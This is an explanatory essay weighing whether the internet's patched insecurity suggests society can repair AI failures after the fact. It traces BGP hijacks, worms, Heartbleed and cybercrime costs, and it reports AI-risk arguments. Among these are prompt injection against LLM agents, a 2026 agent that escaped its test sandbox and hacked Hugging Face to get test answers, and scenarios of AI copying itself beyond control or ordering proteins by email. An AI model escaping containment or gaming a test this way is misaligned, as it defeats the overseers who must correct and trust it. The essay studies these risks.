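# Does the patched, insecure internet show that civilization can muddle through AI failures?

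## What is the argument, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

The internet runs on software with many security flaws. Manufacturers often learn of a flaw only after people have installed the product, and then send out a patch. Criminals and spies have exploited such flaws for decades, yet billions of people still bank, shop and work online. Some people in the debate over AI risk treat this record as a precedent. They argue that since civilization got by with an insecure internet, it can perhaps get by with faulty AI too, fixing the faults as they turn up. Others reply that the internet has so far faced only human attackers, and that the limits of those attackers are much of the reason it has remained usable.

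*What can we learn from insecure domains?* (2024), a short blog post by Logan Zoellner, uses four examples to present the puzzle behind the optimistic view. The first is cryptocurrency, whose holders can lose everything with one click. Zoellner reckons that 99.9% of projects in that field are scams. The second is ordinary computers, because Zoellner believes that basically every machine on the internet carries several kinds of malicious software. The third is the LLM agent, a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to act for its user, for instance by sending messages or buying things. Such agents were about to reach the public when Zoellner wrote. Zoellner expected them to be very vulnerable to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which the system then obeys) and expected millions of people to trust them with money anyway.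 The fourth is nuclear weapons, which Zoellner considers horribly insecure and prone to error.

Yet people of normal intelligence use the first three every day without losing all their money, even though cleverer people stand to gain by robbing them. And nuclear weapons have not ended the world. Zoellner asks, "If the world is so fragile, why does it keep not ending?" and calls each case a standing challenge to the "fragile world hypothesis", roughly the idea that one serious mistake with a dangerous technology would finish civilization.

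Some of this is exaggerated for effect. One reader replied under the post that most computers are probably under constant attack rather than constantly infected. That seems right, but the puzzle remains. A more serious worry is that the four cases may have nothing in common. For example, banks reverse fraudulent card payments, while governments refrain from nuclear war because they fear retaliation. If each insecure technology has avoided disaster for its own reason, no general law covers them, and anyone extending the pattern to advanced AI has to find the particular reason that would apply there.

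### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

To judge the argument, a reader needs a few terms from computer security. MIT's 2026 lecture notes on the subject give an example that can be understood without code. Airlines let business-class passengers change their tickets at any time without a fee, and some booking systems accepted a change even after the passenger had boarded. A passenger could therefore board, move the ticket to the next flight, and repeat this indefinitely.

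The booking system had a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, in this case boarding, changing the ticket and boarding again. A *patch* is a change to software, issued after release, that removes a vulnerability or other fault. The airline's patch would reject any ticket change after the passenger has boarded. Even this small rule can require a new connection between systems, because the gate computer now has to send boarding records to the reservation system.

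A *zero-day* is a vulnerability for which no patch exists when someone first finds or uses it. The ticket trick is a zero-day if a passenger discovers it before the airline has a fix. A *worm* is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. For example, it might break into an office computer through a flaw in the file-sharing software, copy itself there, and then look for other computers with the same flaw.

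### The optimistic argument

Zoellner asks why insecure systems keep working and leaves the question open. Someone who wants to draw comfort about AI from the internet's history needs an argument of roughly this shape:

1. The internet was insecure from the start.
2. Intelligent attackers had every chance to wreck it, and many had a financial motive to attack it.
3. Repair after the fact kept it usable.
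4. The failures of AI systems resemble security failures.
5. So repair after the fact will probably do for AI as well.

Few people dispute the first two premises. The third combines an observation, that the internet stayed usable, with a causal claim, that repair is the reason. Zoellner's examples support only the observation. A bank that refunds a stolen payment, for example, has protected its customer without repairing any software. If refunds, police work and the modest aims of thieves mainly kept the internet usable, its record is much weaker evidence for patching than it looks.

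The fourth premise is an analogy, and some writers defend it. In *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*, maraoz describes a vulnerability as a mismatch between what a programmer intended and what the program does, and argues that software security is the correct model for thinking about very capable AI. On that broad definition, an AI with unwanted goals has a large vulnerability. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, which is also optimistic about AI, rejects the analogy because a machine-learning system in training does not face adversaries to the extent that a computer network does. Users may try to trick the finished system, but the system itself doesn't want to be tricked. This is a reasonable ground for optimism, but anyone who relies on it has given up the fourth premise and can no longer cite the internet's survival as evidence about AI.

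### The rival reading

The pessimist starts from the same history:

1. The internet was insecure from the start, and it still is.
2. The harm was bearable because of who the attackers were: people who wanted money, secrets or attention, and who had limited skill and time.
3. A capable misaligned agent would be a different attacker.
4. So decades of bearable harm say little about whether repair after the fact will do for AI.

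A *misaligned agent* is an AI system that acts on its own to pursue goals its developers did not intend. In July 2026, for example, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing its hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, to get the answers to the test. The experts interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word for it.

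The two readings disagree about what explains the survival. According to the MIT notes, imperfect protection is acceptable in many settings because attacks take resources and the prospect of punishment deters attackers. But attacks on computers take few resources. If the resources required did not hold attackers back, something else must have, and the pessimist suggests it was their aims. A gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom needs the hospital to be able to pay, and needs a working financial system in which to spend the money. An AI system with unintended ends may need neither.

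The third premise is the weak point of the rival reading, because nobody has yet seen the kind of attacker it describes. The Hugging Face agent was trying to get test answers, and the damage disclosed in July was limited. So the pessimist has to argue from what a more capable system could do, and the optimist can fairly ask for evidence of that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, use computer security to warn about AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Kraus (2025), in a review titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they group it with space probes and nuclear reactors as a field where engineering is unforgiving. A defence must hold in every odd case that an intelligent adversary might find, and with a superintelligent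 AI, the adversary could be the AI itself. The comparison is an old one in their circle. *AI safety mindset* likens the difficulty of designing against a clever intruder to that of designing something smarter than its designers so that it never becomes an adversary.

Both sides draw on the same history. The optimist notes that people have used the internet for decades despite its flaws, while Yudkowsky and Soares note that skilled people keep failing to close every gap. Both observations can be true. Kraus is wary of relying on either, because historical analogies are informative but can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent.

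### Many tries or one

Behind the two readings stand two general views about how people can make AI safe.

The *iterative view* is that developers can make AI safe by deploying it, watching for failures and correcting them. A company might release a chatbot, learn from complaints that it encourages users' delusions, and retrain it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a developer's version of this view. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive in a sudden jump, so it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. But it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

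Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, similarly argues that alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend) is a process with no fixed endpoint. Hanania compares the more alarming AI incidents to crash tests of cars with the seatbelts and airbags removed. Hanania also notes that the dangers of new technologies usually become apparent quickly, as they did with cars, railways and aeroplanes. That is true, but engineers could learn from early crashes because each one killed few people and left everyone else free to redesign the machine.

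The *single-shot premise* is the claim that nobody could correct the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI. For example, if a system copied itself onto thousands of computers that its developer does not control, the developer could retrain the original, but the copies would keep running. Steven Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example of a superintelligence that spreads across the internet like a virus until no one can unplug it. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes of a "first critical try". People can learn a lot from the failures of weaker systems, which they survive, but not from a failure that kills them. Yudkowsky allows that ordinary science would solve the problem if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

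Both sides accept that developers learn from weak systems, but they disagree about whether the lessons apply to strong ones. Kraus asks Yudkowsky and Soares why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs strong enough to be a point of no return. If capability rises smoothly, a step-by-step approach may keep working. But iteration may fail even without a sudden jump. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that a cycle of testing and fixing does not, in general, tell people which questions to ask. For example, a medieval lord could spend a month watching an enemy run water through a pile of dung and mix the product with charcoal and brimstone, assume it was alchemy, and never ask whether the enemy was making gunpowder.

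### What "muddling through" means

Lindblom (1959) established the phrase "muddling through" in political science with *The science of "muddling" through*, a paper about how administrators make policy. Lindblom imagines an official responsible for policy on inflation. The official could begin by ranking every relevant value, including full employment, reasonable profits, protecting small savings and avoiding a stock-market crash. The official would then list all possible policies, from abolishing markets and prices to removing all public controls, and compare them systematically to find the one that best serves those values. Lindblom remarks that this would take a prodigious inquiry into what members of society want, and equally prodigious calculations.

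Alternatively, the official could aim at one simple goal, such as keeping prices level, allow for a few others, and ignore the rest for now. Lindblom called the comprehensive method the "root" and the limited one the "branch". The economist John Kay summarizes the branch method as working outward from the present situation, step by step. The Texas Politics Project's *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* describes the result as small changes to existing policy, and notes that Lindblom approved of it. Muddling through, in this sense, is a defensible method rather than an admission of incompetence.

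Patching fits the description well, because engineers fixed what had broken in the internet rather than redesigning it from first principles. The University of Utah's teaching notes on Lindblom advise the practitioner to learn, adjust and keep options open, so the method works only if a mistake leaves some options. An official who misjudges an interest rate, for example, can change it next month. But according to the single-shot premise, this condition will not hold for powerful AI.

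In the AI debate, "muddling through" has come to be used more loosely, for two different claims. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues against a forecast that business will go on more or less as usual, only faster and messier, and that the result will be okay. The post grants much of this, including informative experiments on near-human AI and working defences against systems that try to run out of control. It still expects competition among AIs to push most ordinary humans out within decades unless very strong safeguards come early. A commenter from the "muddle through" camp replied without defending the forecast. The commenter would hardly call a good outcome likely, but thinks that trying to plan for a future nobody can foresee would make things worse, much as an observer of the first steam engines in 1712 could not have planned for everything that followed.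 This is a claim about the best available policy, and it could be right even if the odds are poor. If the internet's history supports either claim, it has to be the forecast.

### Three separate questions

People who argue from the internet to AI often slide between three questions.

*Will the internet stay usable?* The question is whether banks, hospitals and shops can keep working online while attackers keep finding flaws. Zoellner's observation that ordinary people get by is direct evidence on this, at least for past attackers and tools.

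*Does a usable internet protect people from a hostile AI?* The link between a usable internet and safety is much weaker here. In the example Yudkowsky usually gives, and repeats in *AGI Ruin*, an AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix what arrives. The details are speculative, but every step depends on working email, payments and deliveries, so a healthy internet would not prevent the attack. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* presents the contrary argument that if engineers could make computers as secure against malicious software as the best ciphers are against codebreakers, an AI's intelligence and goals would cease to matter, because some calculations would be beyond any machine. That may be so, but the internet has never been that secure, which is why people have to keep patching it.

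*Can developers patch the AI systems themselves?* Engineers can read ordinary software line by line and look for the faulty instruction. A large language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and, as Kraus puts it, nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers and understand the behaviour they produce. Developers can retrain a model when it misbehaves, and from the outside this looks like patching. Yudkowsky worries in *AGI Ruin* that a problem suppressed this way may come back once the system is more capable.

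The answers can differ. Companies might use AI to find and fix flaws in their networks so well that the internet becomes safer than ever, while that AI has a fault of its own that no one knows how to remove.

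## How was the internet built without security, and what kept it usable?

The internet's designers thought about security, but they expected the danger to come from outside. Bibliobytes' *Internet of Crime?* (2015) quotes a Washington Post interview with David Clark, an MIT scientist who worked on the early network. Clark says the designers knew that untrustworthy people existed and "thought we could exclude them". That was a sensible plan in the 1970s, when the network joined a small number of universities, laboratories and military sites, and nearly everyone on it worked for an institution that could discipline them.

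So computers on the network accepted information from each other without checking it. Many kept a list of other computers whose users could log in without a password. The mail protocol let the sending computer state who a message came from, and the receiving computer did not verify it. The naming system turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a machine. A computer that asked for an address accepted the first plausible reply, so an attacker who answered fastest could direct it to the wrong machine. Engineers have since added signatures to both mail and naming, but each operator has to turn them on.

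Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, gave a plainer reason in an interview quoted in KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*. He had been working on the network for five years and wanted to see whether it worked. Building in public-key cryptography, then a very new way for strangers to exchange secret or signed messages, would have delayed that. Cerf adds that security is "retrofittable into the internet", which is more or less the optimist's view of AI. KnowBe4, which sells security training, doubts that security can be retrofitted, and recalls that the US National Security Agency resisted encryption of the protocols in 1978.

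CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity* quotes another network pioneer, David Crocker, who calls it silly to think engineers could have solved these problems 30 or 40 years ago when they can't solve them now. That seems a fair defence of the designers, and it also suggests that retrofitting security is harder than Cerf's remark implies. The protocol for routing traffic is a good test of that.

### BGP, a gap that is still only partly closed

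The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, such as those of phone companies, universities and cloud providers. They exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, the neighbours pass the announcements on, and routers use them to decide where to send traffic. *Right the Ship* (2025) explains that a router cannot authenticate the announcements its neighbours send. A network can therefore announce someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and receive their traffic. Engineers call this a hijack. When two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block, so a hijacker can take traffic just by announcing a smaller block than the owner does.

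A hacker warned the US Congress in 1998 that this kind of flaw could bring down the internet in 30 minutes. In 2003 the Bush administration called fixing it a vital national interest. By 2010 very little had happened, according to GigaLaw's *Internet traffic hijackings remain unfixed flaw* (2010).

The owner of a block of addresses can now publish a signed *origin record*, which names the network that may announce it. Other networks can then *filter* announcements by checking them against the records and dropping those that don't match. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that 60.3% of routes for IPv4, the older and still common type of address, had a valid origin record in February 2026. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) reports a slightly different count, in which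 records covered 67.4% of all routes at the end of June. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% within a few months of 2026.

Filtering lags well behind. APNIC found it at only 26.6% of the points from which it measures. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did not filter at all and only 12.3% had full protection. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) measured 21,827 networks and found 2,942 protected. Only 1,127 of those did the filtering themselves, and larger providers did it for the rest.

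The situation is better than these numbers suggest, because large providers carry much of the world's traffic. Kentik finds that an announcement that contradicts the records rarely reaches more than a third of the internet. But operators have a weak incentive to filter. Publishing a record protects an operator's own addresses at little risk, while filtering mostly protects other people and may cut off a customer whose record contains a mistake.

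Even full filtering would leave a large security gap, because an origin record lists who may announce a block but not the path the traffic takes. A hijacker can add the rightful owner's number to the end of a false path. Engineers have designed a protocol, BGPsec, that signs every step of the path, but almost nobody uses it. Any network on the path that hasn't adopted it strips out the signatures, so early adopters gain almost nothing. A newer, more modest scheme, in which networks publish a list of their legitimate providers, can work with partial adoption. In early 2026, about 0.5% of networks had published such a list, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

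An attacker used this hole in August 2026 against Softaculous, which makes Virtualizor, a program that hosting companies use to manage their servers. Softaculous used addresses belonging to Hetzner, a large German host. Hetzner announced them as part of a block of 65,536, and the attacker announced just the 256 that included the Softaculous update server. The origin check accepted the hijack as valid because the false path ended in Hetzner's number and Hetzner's record allowed announcements of blocks as small as 256 addresses (Madory, 2026, *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*).

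The attacker then asked Let's Encrypt for a certificate in the company's name. Browsers and other programs use these certificates to recognise a genuine site. Let's Encrypt guards against hijacks by checking from several places at once, but this hijack had spread so widely that enough of the checks reached the attacker's machine for the certificate to be issued. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) says that a small number of servers received a malicious update as a result. After about twelve hours Hetzner announced the same 256 addresses itself, and the diversion stopped within minutes, without a patch. Hetzner later withdrew that announcement, the hijack came back for another ten hours, and Hetzner had to step in again.

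Madory thinks a stricter record could have kept the hijack from spreading far enough to fool Let's Encrypt, but warns against exaggerating the value of origin checks, which mainly stop innocent mistakes. Servillo and colleagues conclude more generally from the fifteen years they review that designs with stronger guarantees made no headway, while weaker ones that networks could adopt one at a time did. This matches Lindblom's branch method almost exactly. It has made routing noticeably safer, but routing is still not fully secure after more than three decades.

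### The institutions that came out of the worms

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released the first worm to spread widely. HSToday's *A Flaw In the Design* recounts that Clark was chairing a meeting of network engineers when the news came in. The worm guessed passwords, exploited flaws in two common programs, and used the lists of trusted computers to get from one machine to the next. Peter and Dorothy Denning say in American Scientist (2016) that it took down about 10% of the internet in a few hours. The worm also led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, the first standing group where anyone could report an attack and get warnings.

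By the late 1990s, security companies were using different names for the same flaw, so an administrator with two scanning tools could not easily tell whether the tools had found one vulnerability or two. In 1999 MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, started a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a *CVE*, has its own number.

Around the same time, a new worm or virus began to knock out large parts of the internet every few months. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) describes leading an investment bank's response to several of them, including Code Red and Nimda in 2001. The bank had a strong security team and a proper programme for handling vulnerabilities, but Healey says none of it mattered. The worms spread because nearly every computer ran the same Microsoft software with the same flaws.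 Under pressure from customers and governments, Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features in early 2002. For two months, its security engineers taught some 8,500 employees to design safer software.

Retraining programmers did not fix software that people had already installed, and the worms continued. In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so that administrators could set aside time to test and install them. In 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on a firewall (a filter on incoming connections) by default and prompted users to accept automatic updates. Bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, date back to the browser company Netscape in 1995, but most large software companies adopted them only after 2010.

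Nobody planned these measures as a system, but together they address most of the points where a repair can stall. Bounties encourage people to report a flaw rather than sell it, the catalogue helps people confirm they are discussing the same flaw, and automatic updates reduce *patch lag*, the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given machine.

### One repair from start to finish

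Heartbleed, a vulnerability that became public in April 2014, is a good example of a full repair because researchers measured it unusually well. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. An OpenSSL feature let one computer check that another was still there by sending a short message, stating its length, and getting the same message back. The receiving computer relied on the stated length, so an attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive those characters plus whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key. The faulty code had been in released versions for two years before the flaw became public.

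Later in 2014, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, reconstructed the sequence of events:

1. *Discovery.* Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on 21 March. Google fixed its own servers the same day.
2. *Private report.* Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. A security firm, Codenomicon, found the same flaw independently on 2 April and told Finland's cybersecurity centre the next day.
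3. *Patch.* OpenSSL released a corrected version on 7 April. The correction was a simple check that discards any message whose stated length is greater than its real length.
4. *Public notice.* OpenSSL published its warning about three hours later.
5. *Installation.* All but five of the 100 most popular websites were safe within 22 hours, and all of the top 500 within 48.
6. *Measurement.* From 9 April researchers scanned the internet repeatedly to count the servers that remained vulnerable.

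The plan behind such a sequence is *coordinated disclosure*, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, and the public learns of it only once a patch is ready or a deadline has passed. This only partly worked for Heartbleed. A few companies, including Cloudflare and Akamai, heard early and protected their servers. But once the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found the flaw separately, it decided to publish. Cisco, Juniper and the makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, found out when the public did.

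Attackers were also quick, and the first attempt that Durumeric and colleagues could see came 21 and a half hours after the announcement. They found no sign of earlier attacks in stored traffic from four networks. This suggests there was no earlier mass scanning, but their search could easily have missed a spy agency that picked its targets carefully.

The scans show that patching was fast at first and then slow. The researchers estimate that between 24% and 55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. Two days after the announcement, 11.5% still were, and by 4 June, 3.1%. Among all encrypted web servers, the share fell from 6.0% to 1.9% over the same eight weeks. Most of the improvement came in the first two weeks. The true figures were probably a little higher, because the scanner wrongly passed between 6.5% and 10.5% of the machines it tested. Robert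 Graham, who ran separate scans and counted fewer vulnerable servers overall, found the same pattern. According to ITPro's *Heartbleed bug still a risk for 300,000 unpatched servers*, his count fell from about 600,000 to 318,239 within a month, and then by only 9,000 more.

More than half of the machines still vulnerable to Heartbleed in a scan of 24 April were printers, cameras, firewalls and similar devices, many of which their owners probably had no way to patch. Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators responsible for most of the rest, a random half on 28 April and the other half nine days later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the group that had not yet been emailed. All 17 operators who answered a survey said they had already known about Heartbleed. They usually explained that they had missed some machines or did not control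 them.

Repairing the websites that most people used took a day or two, about as long as attackers needed to begin attacking, so this was not a failure. The weakness was in the machines that nobody maintained.

### Slammer and the limits of human speed

The SQL Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 left people far less time. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server and in a smaller version bundled with other products, so many owners did not know they had it. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, in July 2002, but at least 75,000 machines still lacked it, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

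Slammer was 376 bytes long, small enough to fit in a single packet of data. Code Red had to open a connection to each possible victim and wait for an answer. Slammer sent copies of itself to random addresses without waiting, so only the infected machine's bandwidth limited how fast it could spread. Early on, the average infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Starting from one machine, *n* doublings produce 2ⁿ machines. Since 2¹⁶ is 65,536, reaching 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, and 16.2 × 8.5 seconds is about 138 seconds. The same sum for Code Red gives a very different answer:

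| | Code Red (July 2001) | Slammer (January 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| Doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Doublings from one machine | 18.5 | 16.2 |
| Time if nothing slows the spread | 11.4 hours | 2 minutes 18 seconds |

The real spread took longer, because after about three minutes the worm had clogged so many connections that it slowed its own spread. It still reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began to block its traffic within an hour. That is quick for people who had to notice the problem on a Saturday, work out what it was and change their equipment, but it is about 26 times as long as unchecked spread would have taken.

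Better patching would have protected the patched machines but given the others little extra time. A worm that picks addresses at random finds victims at a rate proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so halving that number doubles the worm's doubling time. If nine in ten of the victims had installed the patch, the worm would have needed about 12.9 doublings of 85 seconds each, or 18 minutes, to infect the remaining 7,500. Moore and colleagues conclude that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

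According to the paper, Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and, at its peak rate, would have scanned over 90% of all internet addresses in a little more than ten minutes. Scanning an address meant only sending it a copy of the worm. Healey's account conflates the two figures, and people often say that Slammer hit 90% of the internet in ten minutes, but neither figure means that 90% of the internet was infected. Roughly 170 million machines were online at the time, and the 75,000 infected were less than 0.05% of them.

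### What got services running again

The optimistic argument is broadly right that repair after the fact kept the internet usable in these cases, but much of that repair was not patching. A patch stops further use of a flaw, but it doesn't recover what an attacker has already taken or remove what they left behind. After Heartbleed, a server that had leaked its private key also needed a new key and a new certificate. Among popular sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% of machines had a patch within a month, but only about 10% of sites replaced their certificates. Of those sites, 14% kept the same key, which made the replacement useless.

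Worms that installed backdoors required harsher measures. After Nimda, the Carnegie Mellon team advised owners of infected machines to wipe the disk and reinstall everything. Healey recalls that in 2021, after hackers linked to China broke into tens of thousands of machines through a flaw in Microsoft's mail server, the US Justice Department got a court order to enter victims' computers and remove what the hackers had installed.

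Disconnection was the other standard remedy. In 1988 many sites disconnected from the network to keep the Morris worm out. Programmers at Berkeley had fixes ready within about half a day, but some of the people who needed them had disconnected from the network that carried them. After Slammer, Healey's bank went without internet access for a week while it patched, which was possible because a bank in 2003 still had other ways to work.

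Slammer itself was easy to remove. An expert quoted by IT World Canada said the cure was to restart the server, then patch it or close the port, the numbered channel through which the worm got in. Most of the damage came from congestion, as Moore and colleagues explain in their later *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), so blocking that port on the network restored services even where machines were still infected. This worked because hardly anything important used the port. If the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. And if the worm had stopped scanning after ten minutes, there would have been little traffic to block. Moore and colleagues thought it might then have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and that nobody would ever have found many of the infected machines.

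## How much harm has the insecurity done?

People reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI received just over a million complaints, most of them American. The US economy was producing $31.49 trillion a year at the end of 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026), so the reported losses were about 0.07% of national output.

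Most of that money has little to do with software flaws. Fraud makes up 85% of it. The largest item, at $8.6 billion, is investment fraud, in which victims often send the money to a fake trading site themselves, something no patch can prevent. The FBI lists five kinds of complaint as "cyber threats": data breaches, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), other malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and thefts of phone numbers. Together they account for about $518 million, or 2.5% of the total.

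That figure is surely too low. Ransomware contributes only $32 million to it, an amount the FBI itself calls artificially low because it usually leaves out lost business and repairs, and because some victims report no amount. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) adds that much fraud relies on personal data stolen in break-ins, so an unknown part of the fraud total is also due to insecurity.

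Victims also get some of the money back. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves tried to move in the cases it handled in 2025.

But most victims never complain to the FBI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America puts the true American loss at $148.2 billion. That would be a little under 0.5% of US output. Lukosiute and colleagues, writing for the research group GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates and then made their own for the whole world of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That is about 0.5% of world output, with a range of about 0.1% to 1%.

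Lukosiute and colleagues' figure for businesses shows how much guesswork such estimates involve. In a British government survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack within a year, 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost each of these firms £8,260 on average. That averages about $726 across all British businesses. The researchers multiply this by 3 to cover the firms' other incidents, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to get from Britain to the world. The result is about $176 billion, which they round to $200 billion. They call the factor of 3 a subjective judgement.

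### Losses and the cost of preventing them

The most careful attempt to sort these costs out came from a group led by Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge. Detica, a part of the arms company BAE, had estimated in 2011 that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, of which £21 billion was the cost to companies of stolen secrets and espionage. Few experts believed it, and the Ministry of Defence asked for a second opinion. In 2012 Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, divided the cost to society into three parts:

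- *Direct losses* fall on the victim, such as money taken from a bank account and the time spent resetting passwords.
- *Indirect losses* fall on society because the crime exists at all. For example, a bank keeps more branch staff because some customers don't trust its website.
- *Defence costs* pay for prevention, including antivirus software, spam filters and police work.

Anderson and colleagues counted the criminals' revenue separately, because criminals often earn far less than they cost everyone else. The botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars on keeping spam out. Patching is also a defence cost, and the researchers assumed that software makers spent about $1 billion a year on it worldwide, not counting the cost of installing the patches. Each time Google patched the core of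 the operating system on its employees' workstations, the restarts alone cost it over $1 million in lost work.

Anderson and colleagues estimated that tax fraud, welfare fraud and other old crimes that had moved online cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Card fraud and similar crimes that the internet had transformed cost a few dollars, and crimes that exist only because of computers cost tens of cents. The researchers refused to add up these figures because some were so rough that a total would mislead.

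The group repeated the work seven years later. By then phones had largely replaced PCs and much computing had moved to the cloud, yet *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) found much the same pattern. About half of all property crime was now online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Some crimes had grown quickly, especially business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or a boss and asks for a transfer. Losses from this fraud reported to the FBI rose from $226 million in 2014 to $1.3 billion in 2018 (Clayton 2019, *Plus Ça Change*), and were $3 billion by 2025.

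In both studies, people spent far more defending themselves against the purely digital crimes than they lost to them. Anderson's group concluded that society should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals. That may be right, but the losses are small partly because of the defences, and nobody has measured how large the losses would be without them.

### How one answer can add a billion dollars

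Many of the larger totals come from surveys, and *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, explains why these go wrong. A surveyor asks *n* people what they lost, adds up the answers *x*, and scales the sum to a population of *N*:

estimate = (*N* / *n*) × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ)

SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) quotes an example of a survey of 5,000 people that represents a population of 200 million. Each dollar of loss a respondent claims is multiplied by 40,000, so one person who invents a loss of $25,000 adds $1 billion to the national total. Mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out in an opinion poll, but not in this kind of survey, because nobody can report a negative loss.

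Survey estimates can be wrong even when everyone answers honestly, because a few victims bear most of the losses. A sample of 5,000 will usually miss them, which makes the estimate too low. If the sample happens to include one, the estimate is much too high. Florêncio and Herley found that in most surveys a handful of answers, sometimes only one or two, supplied the majority of the total. The Register (2011) quotes them as saying that such figures are "largely the answers of a handful of people".

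Totals that don't rely on surveys can be worse. RAND, a research organisation, published three models in 2018 that put the worldwide cost at $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, the first two leave out the likelihood of an attack, and the second includes assets that hackers couldn't affect, such as a cornfield. The third extrapolates from incidents bad enough to enter a database, on the assumption that every company in the same industry loses the same share of its revenue. The results make more sense as theoretical maximums than as actual losses.

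The GovAI estimate has a milder form of the problem. The British survey got cost figures from fewer than 80 large businesses, so a single giant employer could move the average a lot. Still, the evidence is good enough to estimate the order of magnitude. Cybercrime probably costs the world between 0.1% and 1% of annual output, which is a lot of money but less than a mild recession costs.

### The worst single events

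An annual total could hide a few very costly events. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected the 24 cyber events since 1998 that hit many victims at once and cost at least $800 million in 2025 money. Together they cost about $356 billion over 27 years, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone.

The two most expensive events, at about $73 billion each, were SoBig and MyDoom, worms that spread by email in 2003 and 2004. These figures are suspect because they match the estimates of Mi2g, a firm that other experts accused of spreading fear. Johansmeyer reasonably replies that the totals look modest even if they are exaggerated. But Johansmeyer's finding that large events have become rarer and cheaper since 2004 is less certain, because the decline depends heavily on the early figures.

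The table adds three attacks on single organisations, which Johansmeyer leaves out.

| Event | Damage | Recovery | Would a patch have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | About $4 billion | Main spread halted within a day; about a week for English hospitals | Yes, one had existed for two months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion | Ten days at the shipping company Maersk | Only partly |
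| Equifax, May to July 2017 | Data on about 147 million people; a settlement of at least $575 million | None possible for the data | Yes, one had existed for two months |
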